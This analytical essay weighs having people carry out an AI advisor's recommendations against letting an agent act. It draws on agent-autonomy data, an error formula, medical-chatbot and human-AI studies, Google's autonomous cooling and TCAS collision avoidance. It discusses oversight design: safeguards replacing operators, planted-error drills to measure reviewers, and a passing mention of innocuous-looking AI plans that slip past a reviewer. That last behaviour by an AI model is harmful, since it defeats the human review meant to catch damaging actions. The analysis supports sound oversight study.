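Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it stops, but not how long people then take to answer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that stops every 45 seconds is hard to leave alone, because the user has hardly started on something else before it stops again. A three-minute delay after a 45-second turn leaves the agent idle for 80 percent of the time.

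The same study used Claude to classify why the agent stopped. The most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, was to let the user choose between approaches. Another 21 percent of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12 percent were to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11 percent were for approval. Fetching a test result often doesn't need a person's judgment, though choosing an approach may. With an advisor, a person runs this kind of errand at nearly every step. Giving the AI read-only access to results would remove some of these waits.

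Inside Anthropic, the average number of times a person intervened in a session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is what one would expect if every step adds a wait. Another possible explanation it gives is that experienced users, who tend to allow more independence, bring harder tasks.

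### Is idle machine time a loss?

A session that is waiting for a person adds little to the AI bill, because customers usually pay for the text a model reads and writes. Using the AI can still be expensive. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that in April 2026 the list price of the company's own use of Claude overtook what it spends on staff, excluding stock compensation. But that is the price of the work Claude does, and it would hardly change if people answered sooner and the amount of work stayed the same.

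The reply is right that a high idle share isn't a loss in itself. When the AI gets faster, every job finishes sooner, but the idle share rises, and so does the person's share of the 20-step job.

How many proposals should be waiting for a person depends on whether prompt results or the person's attention is scarcer. A full waiting room keeps a doctor from running out of patients, which makes sense if the doctor's time is scarce. Firefighters spend much of their shift waiting for a call because fires need an immediate response. Similarly, an engineer with a backlog of routine repairs should have plenty of proposals waiting, while an engineer who protects a bank from intruders should have almost none.

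The queue formula gives a rough idea of how busy to keep someone whose only job is to carry out an AI's recommendations. Each request uses $S/\rho$ minutes of the person's paid time, including their idle minutes, and waits $\rho S/(1-\rho)$ minutes. With $v$ and $d$ as in the cost formula, the total is lowest when

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{d/v}}$$

If delaying a request by a minute costs as much as a minute of the person's time, the person should be busy half the time. If the delay costs nine times as much, they should be busy 25 percent of the time. Keeping them busy 90 percent of the time makes sense only if a minute's delay costs about an 81st as much as a minute of their time. For an engineer paid $60 an hour, that means delaying a request by an hour costs about 75 cents.

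An engineer who can do other useful work between requests wastes less time waiting. But that work makes them slower to respond, unless they can drop it immediately.

What an organization would gain by letting the AI act also depends on whether results or attention are scarcer. If results are scarce, removing the wait is valuable even if the person works just as many minutes as before. If attention is scarce, replying faster to one AI only means replying more slowly to another, and letting the AI act helps only if checking the finished job takes the person less time than performing its steps, as it does in the 20-step job. The organization can use its logs to tell which is scarcer. The waiting did little harm if people were doing something more valuable while the proposals waited, but it may have done a great deal if customers were waiting too.

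## Counting the errors a person adds and the errors a person catches

Having a person carry out an AI advisor's recommendations nearly always takes more working time and causes delay. Whether it also results in more errors depends on how often the advice is wrong and how carefully the person checks it and carries it out.

### How sound advice goes wrong

Suppose three servers are slow, and the AI advises the engineer to save each server's settings, raise its memory limit to 4096 megabytes and then restart it. The engineer can make several kinds of error in following this advice, most of which leave evidence.

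| What goes wrong | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | The engineer never saves the settings | The server's log has no matching command |
| Miscopied value | They type 409 instead of 4096 | The logged command differs from the proposed one |
| Reordered steps | They restart first and raise the limit afterwards, so it has no effect | The time stamps are in the wrong order |
| Half-followed advice | They repair one server and close the job | Commands for the other two are missing, and the fault persists there |
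| Overruled advice | They decide the servers will recover by themselves | The record shows a refusal, and the fault continues |
| Missing context | They don't mention that the trouble began after an update | The AI changes its advice when someone tells it about the update |

Software can find most of the errors a person adds by comparing the AI's proposals with the server's log. But a difference between them isn't always a mistake, because an engineer who enters a different value may be correcting the AI. Someone who knows the system has to judge whether the AI's advice was sound.

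Missing context can lead the AI to recommend the wrong action, even if the engineer then carries it out perfectly. An agent that read the logs itself might have avoided the mistake. In the calculation below, errors from missing context therefore count as advice errors, and everything else in the table counts as an execution error.

### The error formula

Let $a$ be the share of recommendations that contain an advice error, $c$ the catch rate, and $h$ the share of sound recommendations that the person spoils. A job step fails if the person carries out bad advice, which happens at a rate of $a(1-c)$, or spoils good advice, which happens at a rate of $(1-a)h$. So

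$$\text{failure rate under human execution} = a(1-c) + (1-a)h$$

An agent acting on the same recommendations fails at a rate of about $a$.

The following table applies the formula to 1,000 recommendations from each of two advisors, assuming, for illustration, that the person catches 50 percent of advice errors and spoils 3 percent of sound advice.

| | Advisor wrong 10% of the time | Advisor wrong 2% of the time |
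|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Bad recommendations the person stops | 50 | 10 |
| Good recommendations the person spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Failures under human execution | 77 (7.7%) | 39 (3.9%) |
| Failures with an agent | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |

The person is equally careful in both columns, but they prevent almost a quarter of the failures with the worse advisor and nearly double the failures with the better one. This is because the better advisor makes fewer errors for them to catch and gives slightly more good advice for them to carry out wrongly.

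Human execution reduces failures only if the person catches more errors than they add, so that $ac > (1-a)h$. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

$$a > \frac{h}{h+c}$$

If $h$ is 3 percent and $c$ is 50 percent, the person helps only when more than 5.7 percent of the advice is wrong. This break-even point depends heavily on both rates.

| Catch rate | Person spoils 1% of sound advice | Person spoils 3% | Person spoils 5% |
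|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

When the advisor is wrong 2 percent of the time, a person who catches every error but spoils 3 percent of the sound advice makes things worse, because 2.9 percent of steps fail. Carrying out the instructions more accurately would help more than reading them more critically.

The formula's most important assumption is that all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true. It also assumes that a caught error has no consequences, although the person still has to find out what to do instead.

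The comparison also assumes that the advisor and the agent give equally good advice. If people's incomplete descriptions raise the advisor's error rate from 2 to 4 percent, human execution fails 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for an agent that can observe the situation directly.

The formula also leaves out any later check of the agent's work. If a reviewer undoes 30 percent of the agent's errors before they do harm, an agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a failure rate of 7 percent, slightly below the 7.7 percent under human execution.

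All three rates have to refer to the same unit of work, because mixing rates per step with rates per job could easily reverse the result. If 3 percent is the rate per step, the person makes at least one slip in 46 percent of 20-step jobs, which seems high for an engineer typing familiar commands. If it is the rate per job, the rate per step is only about 0.15 percent.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

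*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested what happens when people describe a medical situation to an AI and then act on its answer. The study gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to handle as if they were the patient. It appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but it collected its data between August and October 2024 and used models from that year (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+).

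Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group provided 600 responses.

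| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with participants, compared with about 95 percent when they received the whole scenario. Part of the reason was that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the case, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

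People must then have left at least half of the correct suggestions out of their answers, since the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time and people named one less than 34.5 percent of the time. People were hardly better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the omissions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct, compared with 39 percent of the conditions people listed in their answers.

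The models were also very sensitive to wording. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), two people described a brain hemorrhage with the same symptoms, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot correctly advised the person who reported the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but advised the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the context that goes missing when patients describe their own case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older study the paper cites, doctors could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone for 66 of 80 new outpatients. An AI advisor that asked good questions before recommending anything could presumably recover some of what Bean's participants left out.

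People can't be blamed for the whole 60-point difference in naming conditions, because the models working alone received a complete written scenario, which a medical agent wouldn't have when a patient first contacted it. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient and consult the chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, so more than half of the difference appeared even without a human in the conversation. They chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, about as often as the models alone. The simulated results predicted the human ones poorly, though, so they give only a rough idea of how much of the loss came from people.

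Another limitation is that participants acted out made-up cases. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Stanford researcher Ethan Goh pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health.

### Newer models and trained users

Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with it. So although OpenAI told CNA that its current models answer health questions much better than the one in the study, people may not get much better results from them. One of the study's co-authors, a family doctor, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

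Some of the newer research measures only the quality of the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's health chatbot 30 written scenarios, each in two versions. One contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. A test like this can estimate $a$, and comparing the versions can show how much missing facts matter. But it can't estimate $c$ or $h$, because nobody acts on the answers.

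People with some training may use advice better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed patients with or without a language model. Those with the model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. So losing half of the correct suggestions isn't inevitable. However, the study compared students with and without advice, so it doesn't measure how much good advice the students failed to use.

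The benefit was much less clear with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had help from a language model and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial showed no sign that the advice did harm, and it can't show whether the AI alone would have done better or worse.

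### When people improve on the AI

Many experiments have measured how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the AI's role in most of them resembled an advisor's.

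The effects here are Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with an AI did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

When people were better than the AI alone, combining the two gave better results than either ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse ($g = -0.54$). The second case is more relevant to having people carry out an AI's recommendations, since people usually consider an agent because the AI is already good at the job.

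One set of experiments in the analysis shows the reversal clearly, because the AI had the same accuracy on two different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The error formula implies that people corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on the bird task, where the AI alone was wrong 27 percent of the time and the combination only 10 percent. On the hotel reviews, people must have overruled at least 5.5 percent of the AI's correct answers, and that minimum assumes they corrected none of its errors. If they corrected a fifth of its errors, they overruled about 13 percent of its correct answers.

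Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain both results. They also found that telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. Adding an explanation to every recommendation therefore may not raise the catch rate.

The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.27$). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better ($g = 0.19$), though this gain could be due to chance.

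The results varied widely between experiments, and all of them predate today's models. The experiments also measured decisions, so they are evidence about catching errors and overruling good advice, but not about mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as typing a command into the wrong server. Evidence about trained professionals is similarly mixed. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

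### Chess teams

Branwen uses human-computer chess teams as an example of people going from a help to a liability, a change he dates to around 2007. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the programs took over most of the play, and people, often not grandmasters, added a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. Since the change, people have mostly been limited to preparing openings. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes people who stay in the loop past such a point as "correcting less than they screw up", as the error formula predicts when $a$ falls and $h$ doesn't.

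The records from that period don't show such a clear change. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams in tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated highest, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. Teams therefore still seem to have been competitive with computers around the time Branwen gives for the reversal, though the data doesn't come from games between the two.

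People still disagree about whether human players add anything in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. In the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one side quotes the world champion Jon Edwards, who credits his planning. He describes spending 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a single pawn, in a sequence he thought no computer would find. He didn't win that game. A commenter replies that Edwards won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew. If that is right, the only game he won through play was decided by an opponent's error in carrying out a move.

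In the discussion, those who defend a human role mostly say that players choose which lines the computer should study, or look for mistakes in published openings. A person can do either without entering the moves, so even if people do improve the play, it doesn't follow that they should also carry out the moves.

Branwen makes a similar argument from aviation, where human error now causes most accidents and it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer overall. Accident statistics are weak evidence for this, because they record the errors pilots add but not the ones pilots catch. A pilot who notices and corrects an autopilot fault usually doesn't appear in the statistics.

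### Why the catch rate falls

The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate, but people probably check less as they come to trust the advice. Someone who has seen 100 good recommendations in a row has reason to expect the next one to be good. Reading and judging each proposal takes a minute and a half in the 20-step job. If 10 percent of the advice is wrong and the person catches half the errors, they spend 30 minutes checking for every error they stop. If 2 percent is wrong, they spend 150 minutes, and a busy engineer may reasonably decide to skim.

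People's trust can also grow faster than the advice deserves. If a person misses an error and the damage doesn't appear until much later, the recommendation looks like another success. People may also lose the skill to check recommendations, and Branwen compares them to drivers who follow a GPS. An engineer who has spent a year only pasting in commands may no longer recognize an unusual one.

This argument is plausible but isn't based on measurements, and the decline may not be steady. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people sometimes rely too much on AI and sometimes ignore good suggestions because they distrust automation. An engineer whose server went down after a bad recommendation will probably read the next few carefully. They may also start to overrule sound advice, which would raise $h$ along with $c$.

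If the catch rate does fall as the AI improves, having a person carry out the advice loses its advantage sooner than the earlier calculation suggests. In the example below, the person always spoils 3 percent of sound advice.

| Advice errors | Catch rate | Failures, human execution | Failures, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 6.4% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 4.7% | 2% |

The person's working time falls much less than the protection does. If they stop reading the proposals altogether, they save 30 of the 80 minutes in the 20-step job. They still spend 50 minutes typing commands and reporting results, which is more than the 40 minutes they would need to check an agent's finished work.

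### Rare errors that do the most damage

A person who misses nearly all small errors may still be worth including if they catch the few that would be disastrous. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about settings such as radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. Including people may be right even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of such mistakes, and a comparison of failure rates would not show this benefit.

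To include it, divide the advice errors into kinds. For kind $k$, let $a_k$ be its rate, $c_k$ the share of these errors the person catches, and $D_k$ the damage one of them does. If an execution error does damage $D_h$ on average, the expected loss per recommendation is

$$\text{loss under human execution} = \sum_k a_k(1-c_k)D_k + (1-a)hD_h$$

$$\text{loss with an agent} = \sum_k a_k D_k$$

Suppose 2 percent of the advice is wrong. Most of these errors take 60 minutes to repair, but one in 20 would wipe a database and take 10,000 minutes to repair. The person carrying out the advice catches 10 percent of the ordinary errors and 90 percent of the disastrous ones. The person also makes a mistake carrying out 3 percent of the sound advice, and each of these mistakes takes 60 minutes to repair.

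| | Human execution | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 4.7% | 2% |
| Loss from ordinary advice errors | 1.0 min | 1.1 min |
| Loss from disastrous advice errors | 1.0 min | 10.0 min |
| Loss from execution errors | 1.8 min | 0 min |
| Total loss per recommendation | 3.8 min | 11.1 min |

A person carrying out the recommendations fails more than twice as often as the agent but does about a third of the damage. But the agent would do less damage if more than about one in 40 of the person's own mistakes wiped a database.

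People are most likely to catch a disastrous error when it looks disastrous. Even an engineer who barely reads the proposals may refuse to delete a database, but the same engineer would probably approve a settings change that makes the nightly backup fail silently, or one of Armstrong's innocuous-looking plans.

Bean's participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whichever group they were in, and the control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a condition from the doctors' list of serious ones. The participants had little medical knowledge, so an experienced engineer judging a server command might be much better at recognizing danger. But the severity of an error alone doesn't justify assuming that people will catch it 90 percent of the time.

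Ordinary records are unlikely to show what share of the advisor's errors a person catches. An advisor with a 2 percent error rate would make about ten errors in 500 recommendations. If the person caught five of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, and probably none of the ten would be disastrous. A drill can provide more data. The organization plants plausible but harmful recommendations among the good ones on a test system, without telling people which they are, and counts how many they carry out. If people caught half of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The drill has to look like ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual.

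## Two systems that moved from advice to automatic action

In Google's data centres and many Airbus airliners, people used to carry out a machine's recommendations, and now the machine carries them out itself. Google made the change mainly to save its operators work. Airbus made it because pilots often followed instructions late, weakly or not at all.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the equipment that cools Google's servers. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision,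 and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

By 2018, the AI was setting the equipment itself. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The AI chooses the combination that is predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. A control system at the data centre then checks the settings and applies them, while operators supervise.

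A five-minute cycle allows 288 changes to the settings a day. If every cycle required a change and each took a person four minutes, as in the 20-step job, one data centre would need about 19 hours of work a day. Each change would also take effect only a minute before the next set of readings. Many cycles probably need no change, but the potential workload helps explain why nobody wanted to do this by hand.

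*Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018) quotes Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, as saying that Google wanted the energy savings with less work for operators, and that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes". So he thought that having people carry out the recommendations had taken up operators' time and attention, caused delays and led to errors. The case is good evidence that these problems were large enough for Google to build a new system to avoid them, but neither Fuenffinger nor Gamble and Gao give figures for any of them.

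### Did the autonomous system save more energy?

DeepMind reported in 2016 that the advisory system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. The autonomous system's improvement rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. These figures are not enough to conclude that the autonomous system saved less energy, or that it would have overtaken the advisory system with more time.

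"Up to 40 percent" describes a best result, while 30 percent is an average. The later figure also uses a different measure, the energy needed per ton of cooling (a standard unit of heat removal), which can improve even if total energy use doesn't fall. Google had also restricted the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

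Another problem is that Gamble and Gao compare the autonomous system with performance "before AI control" but don't specify whether this baseline includes the period when operators were following the AI's recommendations. If it does, the 30 percent is in addition to any savings from those recommendations. If the baseline is older, the 30 percent includes them.

The rise from 12 to 30 percent is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to the AI learning from more data, as its training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had been running for less than a year, so the mix of months in the average kept changing. Fuenffinger was impressed by how the AI used winter weather to produce colder water. Adding winter months could therefore have raised the average even if the AI had learned nothing.

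Google could have tested whether autonomy itself saves energy by keeping the same AI at one data centre and alternating each week between automatic control and having operators carry out the AI's recommendations. Over a year, this would have tested both arrangements in every season.

### What replaced the operators

An operator who applied each setting by hand could refuse a bad one, see what happened and correct any problems. Google replaced these functions with eight safeguards.

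| What the operator did | What does it in the autonomous system |
|---|---|
| Vetted the recommendation | The AI estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions it isn't confident in. Two layers of checks compare the rest with the operators' safety limits and then with the local control system's limits. |
| Watched the result | The AI and the equipment stay in constant communication, and software continuously monitors for breaches of the limits. |
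| Stopped and put things right | The system switches to a neutral state after a breach, makes the change smoothly, and can fall back on the ordinary rules that ran the plant before. Operators can override the AI at any time. |

Only the override needs a person to act at the time. Most of the other safeguards depend on limits that people wrote in advance, so they catch an action that would overheat the servers but may let through one that is wasteful. That is acceptable for cooling, where a wasteful setting uses some extra electricity until the AI chooses a better one.

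### Collision warnings that pilots carry out

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets too close. In its usual form it is an advisor, though it follows fixed rules and so isn't an AI in the modern sense. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to switch off the autopilot and follow the instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

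Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns of nearby traffic only 48 seconds before the aircraft reach their closest approach, and issues an instruction at 35 seconds. These thresholds come from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of a 2002 accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

The international standard assumes that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity. Reaching the usual rate of 1,500 feet per minute from level flight takes another 3.1 seconds. The FAA describes the five seconds as the time to reach the full rate, which is stricter. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* gives the assumed delay as 2.5 seconds when TCAS changes its instruction during the encounter.

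A pilot who responds exactly as assumed moves the aircraft by about 710 feet before the closest approach. Each second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet, so a pilot who starts ten seconds late moves the aircraft only about 460 feet.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to examine how pilots respond to resolution advisories (RAs), the instructions TCAS gives. They found 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess about 1,030 of them.

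They judged the responses in two ways. Under the strict method, the aircraft had to have reached the required rate. Under the lenient one, it only had to have reached the rate it could have achieved by then, allowing for a five-second reaction time and normal acceleration.

| Response | Strict, after 8 sec | Strict, after 12 sec | Lenient, after 8 sec | Lenient, after 12 sec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
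| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | not separate | not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The strict method overstates pilots' errors. It counts an aircraft as going in the opposite direction if it was climbing when TCAS instructed it to level off and is still climbing eight seconds later, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. The lenient figures are probably closer to the truth, but they still class almost half of responses as incorrect.

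About two thirds of the instructions were to level off, typically because an aircraft was quickly approaching an altitude where it would have leveled off anyway. Pilots did worse when they had to climb or descend. Under the lenient method, 31 percent of these responses were correct after eight seconds, and 23 percent of pilots hadn't responded.

Poor responses seem to reduce vertical separation. In close encounters with an instruction to descend, aircraft that followed it correctly averaged 407 feet of vertical separation from the other aircraft. Those that responded too weakly averaged 295 feet, and those that went the other way averaged 60. But these averages come from only 4, 12 and 2 cases, respectively.

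Radar also updates only every four seconds, so the timing is approximate, and it can't show why a pilot didn't comply. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Michalski and Drozdowski doubt that this explains most cases, because pilots also ignored instructions at high altitudes, where it is harder to spot other traffic in time.

Lack of practice may be part of the explanation. The data covers more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first instructions, or about one for every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years. Responding takes so little of pilots' time overall that automating it saves hardly any work, so the value of automation has to come from faster and more reliable execution.

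The error formula gives a rough estimate of how often TCAS would have to be wrong for pilots to reduce errors. Even if pilots catch every bad instruction, and we count only the 10 percent who did nothing or went the wrong way, TCAS would have to be wrong more than about 9 percent of the time. This estimate treats every failure to respond as a mistake, though some of those pilots may have been right.

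### The collision over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which gave compatible instructions.

The air traffic controller in Zurich had noticed the conflict late. He was working alone at two workstations, with his visual collision alert and main telephone system out of service. He told the Tupolev to descend, and seven seconds later TCAS instructed it to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions.

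The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes. It also cites contradictory rules. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to follow TCAS. When the two sources disagreed, the Tupolev crew had only seconds to choose and followed their manual, so they weren't careless in overruling TCAS's sound advice.

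Even the Boeing crew, who followed the TCAS instruction, were slower than the standard assumption. They switched off the autopilot after about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds later. The standard assumption is about eight seconds in total.

The Boeing had been flying at 36,000 feet, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level while the Tupolev flew the same path, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. TCAS coordinates its instructions on the assumption that both crews will follow them, so when one crew didn't, it became dangerous for the other to comply. The same can happen with any advisor that gives connected instructions to several people. Measuring each person's catch rate separately would miss this kind of damage.

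### Letting the autopilot follow the instruction

Airbus has developed a system in which the autopilot flies the TCAS instruction. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the permitted range and returns to the selected altitude once the conflict is over. Pilots can take over at any time. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, advises pilots who have the system to leave the autopilot connected but watch it closely.

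In more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, crews kept the autopilot engaged for 91 percent of TCAS instructions. This figure comes from the manufacturer and measures how often pilots accepted the automatic response, not how much safer it made flights.

The best estimate of the effect on safety comes from the *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, produced in 2011 for SESAR, the European air traffic research program. The report simulated encounters between aircraft and assumed that 20 percent of pilots ignore TCAS. The table gives the collision risk as a percentage of the risk without TCAS.

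| How aircraft respond | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond manually, and some ignore TCAS | 32.3% |
| Autopilots respond after 7 sec, but the same share ignore TCAS | 38.6% |
| Autopilots respond after 4 sec, but the same share ignore TCAS | 30.9% |
| Autopilots respond after 7 sec on every aircraft | 22.9% |
| Autopilots respond after 4 sec on every aircraft | 12.5% |

Autopilots that respond after four seconds reduce risk by 19.8 percentage points if every aircraft follows TCAS instructions, but by only 1.4 points if those that didn't follow them before still don't. So most of the benefit comes from more aircraft following the instructions, and little from following them a second sooner. Speed still matters, because a seven-second response with no improvement in compliance is worse than having pilots respond.

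The real effect therefore depends on whether the pilots who would have ignored TCAS leave the autopilot on. Some probably would, because a distracted or undecided pilot doesn't follow a manual TCAS instruction, but a connected autopilot follows it unless the pilot acts to stop it. But the 9 percent of cases in which Airbus crews disconnected the autopilot could include many of the pilots who would have ignored a manual instruction.

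*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes an earlier flight simulator study in which pilots let the autopilot follow the instruction in 83 percent of runs. They generally disconnected it when the guidance was confusing or conflicted with the controller's instructions. The Tupolev crew faced such a conflict between TCAS and the controller, so an automatic response might not have saved them.

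Automatic responses also caused new errors. After a response, pilots had trouble remembering which autopilot settings they had been using and which speed or altitude the controller had assigned. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that the automatic function made pilots more likely to comply fully overall, but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, which can look like flying toward the danger. Training also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

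Automation can also improve the instructions themselves. TCAS has to allow time for a pilot to react, so it must issue an instruction before it is clear that the aircraft will come too close. SESAR tested a version that issued instructions three seconds later and had the autopilot respond after two seconds. Fewer aircraft received instructions, and the instructions conflicted less with the controllers' plans, though some of the other automatic versions were slightly safer. An advisor that has to allow time for a person to respond may therefore need to recommend more unnecessary actions than an agent would take.

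Adoption has been slow despite these advantages. Airbus reported that only slightly more than 30 percent of its A320 family and A330 aircraft had the function activated, although many of the others already had the necessary equipment. Automation also can't help if TCAS is in the wrong mode. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 using a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions, and they think the crew had selected it by mistake in most cases.

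### What made the handovers workable

Four conditions made it practical to let these systems act. The table compares the systems with an open-ended advisor, an AI that people can ask for help with almost any part of their work.

| | Google's cooling | Collision avoidance | Open-ended advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Settings within fixed limits | Climb, descend or level off | Almost anything a person could do |
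| Measure of success | Energy per ton of cooling, within safe temperatures | Distance between the aircraft | Often unclear or disputed |
| Feedback | Every five minutes | Every second | Anywhere from seconds to years |
| Fallback | The plant's ordinary rules | Pilots fly manually | Sometimes none |

Google's AI chooses from billions of possible actions, but their range is narrow. They are all combinations of settings for known equipment, so the operators can decide in advance which ones are too dangerous. Nobody could do the same for an AI that is allowed to send emails, sign contracts and change software, because whether an email is harmful depends on what it says and who reads it.

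With a clear measure and fast feedback, engineers can find out whether the system works, and the software can stop it when it doesn't. Sensors soon show if a cooling setting is bad. But it may take a year to find out whether a pricing policy recommended by an AI drove customers away, and people may still disagree about the answer.

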